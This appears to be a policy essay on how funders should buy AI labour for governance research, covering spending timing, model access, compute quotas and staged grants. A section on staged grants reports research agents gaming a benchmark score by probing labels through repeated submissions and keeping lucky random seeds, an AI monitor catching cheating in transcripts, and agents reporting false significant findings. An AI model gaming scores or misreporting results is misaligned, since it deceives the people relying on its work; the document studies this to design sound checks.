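The two sides also disagree about what is at stake. Carol N (2026), who posted Manifund's article on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains in the comments that MacAskill expects some futures in which humanity survives to be far better than others. He therefore considers aiming for the best of them more valuable than preventing extinction. A donor may see more clearly how to aim for those futures once the explosion is under way. A donor who mainly fears extinction has less reason to wait.

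### A break-even test

A simple formula separates the disagreements. Suppose a funder's investments grow by a factor of R before it spends them. The price of a given amount of work is p0 now and p1 later. The chance that anyone will sell the funder this work later is a, and the work is then worth w times what the same work is worth now. Waiting is better if

R × (p0 / p1) × a × w > 1.

Suppose a funder has $1 million, its investments grow tenfold, and the price of the work rises fivefold. Its $10 million would then buy what $2 million buys today. If the funder has only a 50% chance of access, and later work is worth as much as work done now, the expected value of waiting relative to spending now is 10 × 1/5 × 0.5 × 1 = 1, so waiting gains nothing. The table shows how the result changes when one term is varied at a time.

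| Term changed | New value | Result | Who would contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment growth, R | 100 | 10 | Spenders |
| Investment growth, R | 1.28 (5% a year for five years) | 0.13 | Savers |
| Later price, p1 | Same as now | 5 | Spenders |
| Later price, p1 | 20 times as high | 0.25 | Savers |
| Chance of access, a | 0.9 | 1.8 | Spenders |
| Chance of access, a | 0.1 | 0.2 | Savers |
| Value of later work, w | 3 | 3 | Spenders |
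| Value of later work, w | 0.1 | 0.1 | Savers |

Investment growth is the easiest term to debate using data. An investment has to grow about 58% a year to increase tenfold in five years. *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (Dickens, 2026) generally assumes 5% a year after inflation. A commenter, OscarD, replied that 50–100% would be reasonable, given how well hedge funds that bet on AI have done. He also reasoned that if AI, robotics and chips make up about 3% of the world's capital today and will make up most of it after an intelligence explosion, their owners should see returns of around 30 times. That overstates the return if companies pay for their growth by issuing new shares, since each existing share then represents a smaller part of the company. Dickens answered that other investors can also see how well AI shares have done, so a donor needs some reason to think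 the price is still too low.

The price term compares prices for the same amount of work, so it falls when models become more efficient and rises when buyers compete for scarce chips. The fall in Anthropic's prices with Fable 5.2 favours saving. But in her interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra warned that AI companies might charge outsiders very high prices in crunch time, because they could use the same chips to train more powerful AI. This would also tend to make AI shares more valuable, so R and p1 may rise together. A funder can partly hedge by owning chips or shares in chipmakers.

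Access may be less likely in futures where investments grow most. Cotra expects several companies to be competing closely at the start of crunch time, and therefore to keep selling their best models, but she is very uncertain about what happens after that. A company that pulled far ahead might keep its best systems to itself. Suppose two futures are equally likely. In one, a single company wins, R is 19 and the chance of access is only 0.1. In the other, competition keeps profits down, R is 1 and the chance of access is 0.9. The averages are still 10 and 0.5, as in the break-even example. But with the fivefold price rise, the results are 0.38 and 0.18, which average only 0.28, because the saver has the most money in the future where access is least likely.

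This calculation slightly understates the value of waiting, because it treats money as worthless if the funder can't get access, even though the money could still pay for staff or weaker models. But AI shares may fall, which counts against waiting. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on money from those companies' shares, so the budget could shrink just as the case for scrutiny gets stronger.

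The deepest disagreement is about w. In Manifund's example, the donor's money grows tenfold but its total impact falls to a fiftieth, so if prices and access stay the same, each later dollar does only a five-hundredth as much good. Mowshowitz would also put w close to zero. On MacAskill's view, w could be above 1 for some work because people will later know more about the decisions they face.

The value of w differs between research questions. A paper on the terms of a treaty is worth little after states sign the treaty, so a funder should buy it now if models can write it well enough. If no current model can answer a question at any price, p0 is effectively infinite and the funder has to wait to use AI labour on it. A funder could therefore apply the formula to each question separately, which would probably lead it to buy some work now and save for the rest.

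### Spreading the money over uncertain dates

A funder that is unsure of these numbers can spread its spending over time. Dickens, who was deciding how fast to give away his own savings, assumes that money will no longer matter after the "singularity", the point at which AI transforms everything. If he knew the date, he would give an equal amount each year until then, because early gifts have time to build on one another and he would have better information when making later ones.

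He does not know the date, so he splits the fund between the possibilities. Suppose the singularity is equally likely to come in five years or in ten. He would give away half the fund at 20% a year and the other half at 10% a year. Together, that makes 15% of the original fund in each of the first five years and 5% in each of the next five. With many possible dates, the share to give in year T is the sum of

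p(t) / t

over every year t from T onwards, where p(t) is the probability that the singularity comes in year t. With even odds that it comes within seven years, Dickens's model recommends giving about 20% of the fund in the first year and less each year after that. He would recalculate before each donation.

The model leaves out investment returns, so it cannot settle the dispute with MacAskill and Davidson. It suits a funder who doubts that AI shares will beat the market but doesn't know how much time is left.

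### Work that cannot wait

Some work takes years, however much money or AI labour a funder has. Cotra's examples include physical infrastructure and the stockpiles already mentioned. AI systems may be good at designing new weapons before they are any good at running factories. In the comments on Carol N's post, Denkenberger adds pilot factories and trials of growing crops in simulated nuclear-winter conditions. He would do both well before AI becomes very powerful, because he expects the risk of nuclear war and pandemics to be much higher around then.

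Ideas also take time to spread, which is why Cotra wants public discussion of a treaty to start years ahead. AI systems could later work out the terms quickly, but only if someone thought to ask them. Some evidence also has to be collected before it is too late. To measure what a new law changed, researchers usually need data from before it took effect, and AI agents cannot run those surveys afterwards.

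Manifund points out that a new organisation also needs time to find out what works and to earn the trust of its own staff and of outsiders. Funders need practice as well, and can only learn from a grant once they have seen its results. MacAskill partly shares this worry. He acknowledges that his whole argument might fail if giving money away well on a large scale depends on learning from one real-world attempt after another, because AI labour could not shorten that process.

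Practising with AI labour, however, costs very little. The thousand runs priced earlier would cost about 0.01% of the $500 million that a donor with $10 billion would spend by the end of 2029 under MacAskill's draft. Even a donor committed to saving can afford to find out now which kinds of research agents do well, though paying people to check the papers would cost more. Whether to spend now or wait matters mainly for purchases of hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

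### Moving the budget from salaries to inference

Cotra proposes that foundations shift their spending gradually. She told 80,000 Hours that they should not wait for crunch time to begin, because AI may become good at different kinds of work at different times. She suggests that a foundation keep testing how well AI does the work of each group it funds, and encourage those groups to automate what they can. If AI turned out to be very good at mathematics, for example, the foundation might move its technical grants towards more mathematical research.

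She also suggests accounting separately for spending on grantees' use of AI. Managers could then see what share of the budget it takes, decide whether they are happy with it, and compare its growth with the growth in AI abilities. If they expected crunch time in six years, they could ask whether inference was on course to be a large part of their spending by then.

A foundation that spends 2% of its budget on inference today and wants to reach 50% in six years would need to increase that share by about 71% a year, to 3.4% after one year and 10% after three. If the share is still 3% after three years, the foundation has to either change its plan or prepare for a sudden jump. The share alone doesn't show whether the work is good, because a wasteful agent also raises it. Cotra's regular tests therefore matter as much as the accounts.

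A foundation would find it hard to make a sudden jump in spending. Wiblin imagined its leaders hesitating for fear of spending $10 billion on a false alarm, which Cotra found entirely plausible. She said that grants at Open Philanthropy were usually proposed by a fairly junior employee, who then had to persuade two to four layers of managers. Nobody, she said, would trust that process with a billion-dollar purchase of AI labour.

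The decision would be easier if AI had already taken over much of the foundation's work, because its staff would have seen how useful the systems were. Cotra worries more about a future in which AI is excellent at mathematics and some kinds of safety research but still makes terrible mistakes in grantmaking. The foundation would then have to spend enormous sums on AI labour in those few fields, while its staff had little everyday experience of AI doing good work.

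## Getting models and compute

A foundation that decides to buy AI labour needs a model and chips to run it on. Most buyers use an AI company's API, which provides both. A programme can also run an open-weight model on rented or owned chips, apply for time on a public research computer, or ask an AI company for a free allocation. Each route has a different weakness, and some of these weaknesses matter only if the best models become scarce.

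### API credits

API credits give a programme access to the best models sold to the public. The programme needs no engineers to maintain hardware, pays only for what it uses and can stop at any time. At the prices given earlier, there seems to be little reason to use anything else for a trial of a few hundred runs.

A programme that depends on credits for years faces more risks, because the developer sets the price, limits how much each customer can use, and can retire a model. Once a model is retired, nobody can exactly rerun the studies that used it. The developer also receives everything the customer sends, although some contracts stop it from keeping the text. Sharing that text is awkward for an institute working out how to regulate the same developer, or for a ministry preparing for a negotiation.

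### Open-weight models

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and an institute that runs one on its own chips can keep its drafts private. However, open-weight models are somewhat less capable than closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures this gap in days by finding when a closed model on public sale first matched an open-weight model's score on an index that puts models from different years on one scale.

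On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Fable 5.2 now led with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and the gap grew to 93 days because no better open-weight model appeared in the next 29 days.

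The gap was much wider in 2023. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a combined score of 75.7 points and the open-weight Llama-2-70B 39.9. By December 2024, an open-weight model was within two points of GPT-4o. Since then the gap has not closed steadily. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it was released in January 2025, about twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro was at its release.

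By other measures, the open models are further behind. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, finds an average gap of four months since January 2026, roughly the difference in ability between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. One likely reason is that some developers train their models on material close to the public questions. A new question about treaty verification is more like a secret test question, so a governance programme should probably expect the larger gap, and should try both open and closed models on its own questions before choosing.

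Open-weight models can be cheaper. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2.11 per test task and Claude Opus 5.5 costs 2.8 times as much, according to a Korean news report (송, 2026, *키미 K3.1 프로, 오푸스 5.5보다 작업당 비용 2.8배 저렴*). But Kimi is slower and writes longer answers, which take more work to read.

Running such a model privately takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte each it needs 2,800 gigabytes of chip memory. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so the institute needs 35 chips just to load the model, or 40 if it rents them in the usual groups of eight. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, 40 chips cost $2,880 a day, which would pay for about 1,365 tasks at $2.11 each. Renting saves money only if the institute has more tasks than that every day and the chips can complete them. Storing each parameter in half a byte would roughly halve the hardware needed, but it usually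 lowers the model's quality somewhat.

Few governance programmes have that much work. Most would do better to buy Kimi by the token from a company that hosts open-weight models, and rent chips only for confidential projects. They should also check how a model handles the politics of its home country. Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", which could affect a model's analysis of a treaty between China and the United States.

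### If the best models stop being for sale

In Cotra's 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin called access the biggest challenge for an outside funder that wants to buy AI labour in crunch time. The funder faces high prices and the risk that the leading company will not sell its best model at all.

A company might withhold its best model to protect its secrets and use the model to build an even better one. It would sell only a weaker version, just good enough to beat its rivals' products. Cotra thinks competition makes this hard. Investors want earnings, and the company can't reassure them by revealing a superintelligence it wants to keep secret. She guesses that the leading companies will be within about a month of each other when crunch time begins.

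Even a lead of one month could matter a great deal later. If growth speeds up as AI improves AI, the same head start in time becomes a growing advantage in ability, whereas if two companies grow at the same constant rate, the leader's percentage advantage stays the same. Suppose, for illustration, that a company's ability is proportional to 1/m, where m is the number of months until its growth curve becomes vertical. A leader m months from that point is then (m + d)/m times as capable as a follower d months behind.

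| Months left for the leader | Advantage over a follower one month behind | Advantage over a follower three months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.04 times | 1.13 times |
| 6 | 1.17 times | 1.5 times |
| 3 | 1.33 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 4 times |

No real curve becomes vertical, but the last column shows the risk of treating open-weight models as a full substitute. A three-month lag, about the size of Kimi's in December 2026, is tolerable while progress is steady but could be crippling in an intelligence explosion.

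A funder that cannot afford the leading companies' prices can still look for chips elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. It expects their share to grow, perhaps by a lot within a few years. As it grows, the amount they are willing to pay will increasingly set the price for everyone.

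Cotra's simplest hedge is to buy shares in chipmakers such as Nvidia, but this protects a funder only partly, because the shares may not rise as fast as the price of compute. If a foundation buys $10 million of shares and they triple in value while compute becomes five times as expensive, its $30 million will buy only as much compute as $6 million buys today.

A foundation that owns chips avoids this mismatch, since a chip does the same work whatever its market price. Cotra suggests renting the chips to commercial users in ordinary times and taking them back for crunch time. But the foundation would have to run or supervise a data centre business and replace the chips as they aged. It would also need a model to run on them, which would have to be an open-weight model unless the foundation had a deal with a leading company.

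Cotra says little about what such a deal would contain. A company is unlikely to hand its most valuable weights to a charity's data centre, where someone might steal them. It might more readily sell an option to buy a fixed amount of inference, run on the company's own chips, at a price agreed today. The contract would have to cover the best model the company uses internally, or the company could meet its obligation with an old one. Even then, a company close to decisive power might prefer to break the contract and pay damages. A foundation has the most bargaining power while several companies still want its business, so it has reason to negotiate early even if it plans to spend the money later.

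### What companies have promised

A free allocation from an AI company could solve both problems, and might include models that are not yet on sale. But the company would have a strong interest in the findings, and could end the arrangement whenever it needed the chips. The best-known promise of this kind, which a company made to its own staff, went badly.

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The company said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured to date to the effort over the next four years. This was a smaller promise than it seemed, because that amount would be only 2.5% of the company's total compute once the total had grown eightfold. OpenAI also gave no yearly schedule, so nobody could tell after one year whether it was behind.

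Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his group had sometimes struggled for compute. *Fortune*, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, reported the same month that the team never came close to receiving 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for chips.

More recently, companies have published measurements of their current compute use, not commitments. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026. The estimate covers one week and excludes compute used to serve customers, so safety's share of Anthropic's total compute was lower. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it would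 expect its numbers to change if developers coordinated a slowdown. It also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations the kind of access its internal risk teams have, but this access is for checking the company, and the plan gives outside researchers no AI labour for their own questions.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring of its AI systems needs about 20% extra compute. This figure is easy to confuse with the company's old 20% pledge, but the extra compute is used to operate the systems safely, and none of it goes to research.

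None of these figures separates out research on society or governance, so an institute that wants a company's compute for such work has no published share to cite and has to negotiate for itself.

### Writing a quota into law

A government could require companies to use a set share of their compute for safety or public-interest research, but it would first have to define what counts. A technique for detecting dishonesty in a model is safety research, but it may also help the company build a more reliable product. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, note that the definition hardest to cheat would class everything an AI company does as capabilities work, meaning work that makes AI more powerful. They allow some exceptions so that companies can still do safety research, but would class doubtful cases as capabilities work,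 because companies will relabel capabilities work as safety research where they can.

If a company has a quota for safety research, any work wrongly counted towards it reduces the amount of real research done. For example, a policy simulation run by agents might count as societal research while the company uses the agents' records to train its next model.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how an audit of a company's compute use could work. The company logs every job on its chips, including who started it, what model or data it used and how many chip-hours it took. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, then uses AI classifiers and people to sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Perhaps every two weeks, it publishes the totals, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classified as non-capabilities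 work. An outside auditor checks the report.

The auditor has to confirm that the chips it can see did what the company reported. It also has to rule out hidden chips doing something else, as Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. Still, Anthropic considers compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as quoted by Wheatley (2026) in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*.

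Dean and Larsen accept that their basic method would fail against a company determined to cheat. They think extra measures could keep an audit's error to about 6%. If they mean 6% of all compute, the error is larger than all the research a small quota would protect. The table shows their example of a company's compute before and after a shift away from capabilities research. It leaves out the 1–2% that serves customers and also provides training data.

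| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

An auditor with an error of six percentage points could easily tell 64% from 19%, but could not reliably tell 4% from 8%. A cap on capabilities research is therefore much easier to enforce than a small minimum for safety research. In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year.

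Institutes that buy API credits also have a stake in where a company finds the compute for a quota. The company can take it from capabilities research or from customers, who include governance researchers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, builds an economic model of this choice. In one version, developing AI at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly at the start, cuts the chance to 51%, which is within one percentage point of the result from the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research. These figures depend on assumptions about how fast safety research reduces the danger, and nobody knows the true rate. But the model shows that a sensible safety quota could leave less compute for sale to outsiders. The shift in the table would leave more, since it raises the share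 that serves customers from 19% to 51%.

California legislators are considering a bill, SB 27, that would cap the share of compute that the largest developers may use for frontier research and development from April 2027. Senator Josh Becker introduced it on 8 December 2026. It would apply to companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on such work and have trained at least one very large model. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who describe the bill in *Analyzing SB 27*, strongly support it and have advised one of its sponsors.

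The bill would also impose a waiting period after each change to a frontier model, during which the developer could sell the model but could not use it to automate its own frontier research. This would weaken the motive for the secrecy Cotra fears, because a company would gain less by keeping a new model to itself. Neither measure reserves any compute for safety or societal research.

### Agreements between rivals

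Rivals could sign a contract like the one Wiblin suggested without waiting for a new law, but Cotra expected it to conflict with competition law, and American cases suggest why. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the courts have not accepted safety as a general excuse. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because it amounted to saying that competition itself was unreasonable.

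Agreements about research can also break the law. In 1969, the US Justice Department settled a case against the major carmakers, which it had accused of conspiring to hold back the development of pollution controls. AI companies that jointly limited capabilities research would have a better motive, but they too would be agreeing to improve their products more slowly.

A company that sets its own share without consulting its rivals avoids the antitrust problem, though it may fall behind them. Companies that only publish their shares or exchange safety findings would probably face less legal risk than those that agree on a cap. Governments can also make exceptions to antitrust law. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US emergency agency FEMA sponsored an agreement among suppliers of medical goods under a law that gave them a defence against antitrust claims. A similar arrangement for compute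 would need officials willing to sponsor it and able to judge what the companies were doing.

### Public research computers

Universities own few chips compared with industry. *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao et al., 2024) notes that Princeton announced a purchase of 300 H100s in the same week that Meta announced one of 350,000. Academics who had any such chips typically had one to eight, far too few to load Kimi K3.1 Pro. Several governments have set up shared computing resources to help.

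The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in the United States began as a pilot in January 2024. It combines time on government-funded machines with donations from companies. Researchers at American universities and nonprofits, including think tanks, could apply. OpenAI offered the pilot up to $1 million in model credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and societal impacts, which include much governance research. $1 million would pay for about 8,700 runs on GPT-6 Astra at the $115 per run estimated earlier, which is a small supply for a whole country, though it would be a large one for a single institute.

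A California law created CalCompute in September 2025 as a plan for a public computing cluster. The law set up a group to design the cluster, propose who should be able to use it and report by January 2027. It provided no money for chips, and even the planning goes ahead only if the legislature funds it.

The United Kingdom's AI Research Resource is in operation, and its largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. In January 2025 the government promised to expand the country's public AI computing capacity twentyfold by 2030. UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, gives computing time on these machines to researchers based in Britain. It funds social science as well as engineering, but it is less clear how much computing time social scientists have received. Switzerland, where the APE project is based, has a national centre with more than 10,000 H100s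 available to academics, according to Klyman and colleagues.

A grant of chip time does not include a frontier model or engineers to run an open one, so it suits a computer science department better than a policy institute. For governance researchers, this is a bigger obstacle than the number of chips needed. The 40 chips that could hold Kimi K3.1 Pro would be less than 1% of Isambard-AI.

*Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (Heim and Anderljung, 2022), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) while the American scheme was still being planned, recommended letting researchers spend their public compute budgets on models accessed through an API, even ones hosted by private companies. Heim and Anderljung expected companies to stop sharing their best models for download, and pointed out that research using an existing model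 is cheap. Google's PaLM cost an estimated $9 million to $23 million to train, whereas they calculated that a published study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3 probably needed about $24 of API use.

Their forecast was right about the best models, but open-weight models have stayed closer behind than they expected. The proposal still fits governance research well, because it would let a policy institute use the strongest models on sale without managing chips. It would also send public money to AI companies, and it depends on those companies agreeing to take part. Heim and Anderljung considered getting that agreement the biggest challenge, and suggested paying the companies for access and protecting their intellectual property.

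They also wanted the scheme to include monitoring for misuse, and gave generating large amounts of political content as an example of suspicious activity. A programme that produces hundreds of policy papers, or questions thousands of simulated voters, would look much the same to an automated monitor. Governance researchers would need a way to register such projects in advance with reviewers who can tell a policy study from a propaganda campaign.

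## Choosing questions and releasing money in stages

Once a programme has a model and somewhere to run it, it has to choose what the agents will work on. Agents will write a plausible paper on almost any subject for about $64, but a person then needs a day to check it, so a badly chosen question mostly wastes researchers' time rather than the compute budget.

### Six tests for a question

Forethought advises people who want to automate their own work to pick recurring tasks that have clear inputs and outputs and that models can do now or will be able to do soon. Recurring tasks are worth scaling up because a pipeline built once can be used many times.

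Governance questions should pass three more tests. The data should be public, since an AI agent can't persuade a ministry to release its files. An outsider should be able to check the answer. And someone should have a decision to make that depends on the answer, because the field already produces more proposals than its advocates can promote. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Question | Recurs | Self-contained | Within reach | Public data | Checkable | Decision waiting |
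|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did a state's minimum-wage rise reduce employment? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Often |
| How do the definitions in state AI bills differ? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Will a particular AI bill become law this year? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, later | Sometimes |
| Have AI companies kept their published safety promises? | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Sometimes |
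| How should voting work if people can copy digital minds? | No | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| What terms could the US and China accept in an AI agreement? | No | No | Partly | Little | No | If talks begin |

The answer to the minimum-wage question can be only partly checked. Other analysts can rerun the code, but nobody can observe what employment would have been without the law. The comparison of state bills is the least interesting question on the list, but it is the only one that passes every test. A lawyer can check any line of the comparison against the text of the bill.

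A funder that applied the tests mechanically would fund many papers on well-studied topics such as minimum wages. AI-written policy papers tend to do better on these topics, but one more paper also adds least there. The US–China agreement fails most of the tests but may matter more than anything else in the table.

The funder can divide that question instead of dropping it. Agents could record how each past arms-control treaty handled inspections, how long it took to get from proposal to ratification, and what other states did when they caught a party cheating. The answers are in public documents, and a historian could check a sample. Agents could also calculate how many hidden chips an audit with a 6% error would miss. Judging what each government would accept is a job for people who talk to those governments. The voting question is harder to divide, and the funder might reasonably leave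 it to philosophers for now.

### Hobbhahn's staged grant

Hobbhahn's call for $100 million grants includes a method for deciding when to release that much money. An organisation describes a research pipeline that it thinks could use far more compute, and agrees with the funder in advance on what evidence would justify a bigger grant. By default, the evidence is a graph of a proxy measure of safety against money spent on the pipeline. His example of a proxy is the number of distinct, seriously misaligned features that researchers find inside a model, provided a human expert agrees that they are serious and varied.

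| Stage | Total | Compute and scaling the pipeline | Staff and overhead | What releases the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, about a year | $5 million | $3 million | $2 million | The proxy rises with spending, as agreed |
| Second | $14 million | $10 million | $4 million | For example, four more points on the graph with little or no falling-off |
| Third | $108 million | $100 million | $8 million | |

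The third grant might come only a few months after the second. After the third, the organisation would publish its method in enough detail for others to use. It might also help AI companies adopt the method, join one of them, or turn the pipeline into a business. If returns still weren't diminishing, Hobbhahn would consider $1 billion. He would let companies and universities apply as well as nonprofits. He also wants funders to announce the programme publicly, because he thinks applicants don't imagine that anyone would fund projects this large.

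He designed this for technical AI safety. His favourite example is monitoring, where one set of AI systems tries to misbehave unnoticed, another tries to catch it, and researchers can count the catches. He is much less sure about conceptual research. In his experience, current models answer conceptual questions without trying hard to answer them well, and he expects many grants for conceptual work to fail early. Much governance research is similarly conceptual.

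His budget also assumes that people can check the results cheaply. Compute rises from 60% of the first grant to 93% of the third. Suppose a governance programme copied those budgets, and each paper took one $64 run and one $650 day of checking. The first grant would buy about 47,000 papers, and its staff budget would pay for checking one in fifteen. The third would buy about 1.6 million papers, and its staff budget would pay for checking fewer than one in a hundred. The programme could instead use more compute on each question, but it would need evidence that the extra compute improved the answers.

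### When the curve rises for the wrong reason

Alignment researchers have already produced a graph much like the one Hobbhahn wants. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine Claude agents to find ways of training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. A method scored 0 if the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it did as well as a model trained on the correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

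The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. They could submit predictions as often as they liked, so they changed one answer at a time and watched the score to learn the correct label. They also trained with many random starting points and kept the luckiest result. Nobody on the team had predicted these tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the agents were allowed about ten in hundreds of hours of work. When the team tried one of the best methods on a production model, the score rose by half a point, which was within the noise, though the team suspects its own implementation was partly to blame.

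Wen and colleagues recommend testing every method on entirely new datasets. In a follow-up by Anthropic, Claude looked for fixes for ten kinds of alignment failure, and the best ones also worked on tests it had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. An AI monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts. These results suggest that a proxy can stay reliable under heavy optimisation if somebody withholds a second set of tests.

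In the weak-to-strong experiment, agents given different broad directions improved faster than agents left to choose for themselves, who converged on a few approaches. But a long list of specific ideas written in advance worked much worse, because many of them sounded sensible and failed in practice. If governance research is similar, a funder should specify the decision and the data and leave the method open, at least until the agents start estimating effects.

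### Proxies for governance research

A count of findings would be the simplest proxy, but it is nearly worthless. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four frontier agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a statistically significant result between 54% and 98% of the time. In a thousand runs, they would produce 540 to 980 false findings, compared with about 50 from a properly run test at the usual 5% threshold. On Hobbhahn's graph, these false findings would form a straight line.

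The agents do this by looking at the data before they settle on an analysis, much as people do. Given data from a classic 1994 minimum-wage study and told to find the most statistically compelling result, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the numbers looked favourable. Claude Sonnet 5.5 stuck to the same analysis throughout. Gunsilius and colleagues can correct most of the distortion by rerunning the agent on parts of the data, but a funder that only counts findings will miss the distortion.

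A better proxy is the number of findings that survive blind re-analysis, in which a second analyst gets the question and the data but not the answer. The funder has to define survival carefully, because analysts can draw different conclusions from similar estimates. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had two agents each test 20 times whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Claude Code supported the hypothesis in 10% of its runs. When told to look for supporting results, it did so in 90%, though its estimates barely changed. A funder should therefore compare the estimates, using a rule written beforehand for drawing a conclusion from them.

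The funder shouldn't require the two analyses to produce identical numbers, though. When Alizadeh and colleagues gave AI agents a published study's data and methods but not its code, the agents matched the direction and significance of 69% to 78% of its results and almost none of the exact figures. Sensible analysts make different choices about details that papers leave out. A grantee could still game a looser standard by choosing questions with obvious answers, or by using the same model for both analyses so that both contain the same mistake. The funder can prevent much of this by choosing the questions and hiring the second analyst.

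Forecasts are harder to fake because they can eventually be checked against what happens. But checking them is slow, and a grantee can pick easy questions. Suppose agents give each of 100 bills a 2% chance of passing, and two pass. If the funder scores each forecast by the square of its error, the average is 0.0196, which is close to the perfect score of 0 and far better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Anyone who knew that about 2% of bills pass could have done as well. The funder should therefore choose the questions itself and pay only for improvement over that simple guess.

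Counting the questions that officials request is the only one of the three proxies that measures demand, but it doesn't show whether the answers are right. Asking takes an official almost no effort, so a grantee could collect requests from friends or split one request into ten. Officials might also mainly request support for decisions they have already made. A request should count only if the official names the decision and its date before the work starts, and agrees to spend an hour on the result.

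The choice of proxy can affect more than one grant. Forethought points out that a good scoring method for a task tends to speed up AI progress on it, since developers can train on the score and compete over it. Developers would presumably use a bad scoring method in the same way, and produce models that score very well without necessarily doing the task well.

### A worked example with a stopping rule

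Suppose a funder wants agents to answer questions from the research offices of American state legislatures, such as what a neighbouring state's minimum-wage rise did to employment. For each question, ten agent runs, including the blind re-analysis, cost $640, and two days of a researcher's time cost $1,300. Fifty questions cost about $100,000, two-thirds of it for the researcher's time. An answer passes if an official requested it in advance and it holds up in the re-analysis. Outside specialists, whom the funder pays separately, then examine 20 randomly chosen passing answers from each batch. The results here are invented.

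| Batch | Questions | Spending | Answers that pass | Specialists accept | Estimated sound answers per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | $100,000 | 30 | 18 of 20 | 27 |
| 2 | 50 | $100,000 | 28 | 18 of 20 | 25 |
| 3 | 100 | $200,000 | 50 | 17 of 20 | 21 |
| 4 | 200 | $400,000 | 44 | 11 of 20 | 6 |

The first grant, of $400,000, pays for the first three batches. The funder has agreed to release a second grant of the same size if the last column stays above half its starting value. It does, so the funder pays for batch 4. A third grant, of $4 million, would follow under the same condition.

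Total passes still rose with spending in batch 4, from 108 to 152, but the funder stops under two rules it wrote down at the start. First, the yield has dropped below half its initial value, so more money would buy little. Second, the specialists accepted only 11 of the 20 answers, below the minimum of 15. This means the proxy no longer tracks quality, and the grantee has to find out why before spending more. Because the sample is small, the true acceptance rate could easily be anywhere from about 34% to 74%, so the audit would catch a collapse like this one but could miss a slow decline. A third rule would close the programme if, after a year, no official could name a decision that an answer had influenced.

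The amounts are much smaller than Hobbhahn's because state legislatures have a limited number of questions. At the first batch's rate, $100 million would buy 27,000 sound answers, or 540 for each state, so a governance programme may run out of people who want answers long before it runs out of compute to buy.

Funders already release money in stages on a small scale. Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* for automating research and forecasting offers grants that typically run from $10,000 to over $300,000, and may pay larger or longer ones in instalments that depend on progress. Julian Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, says a grantmaker can also make the second half of an ordinary grant conditional on milestones. Hobbhahn adds the jump in size between stages.

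### Who can place the money

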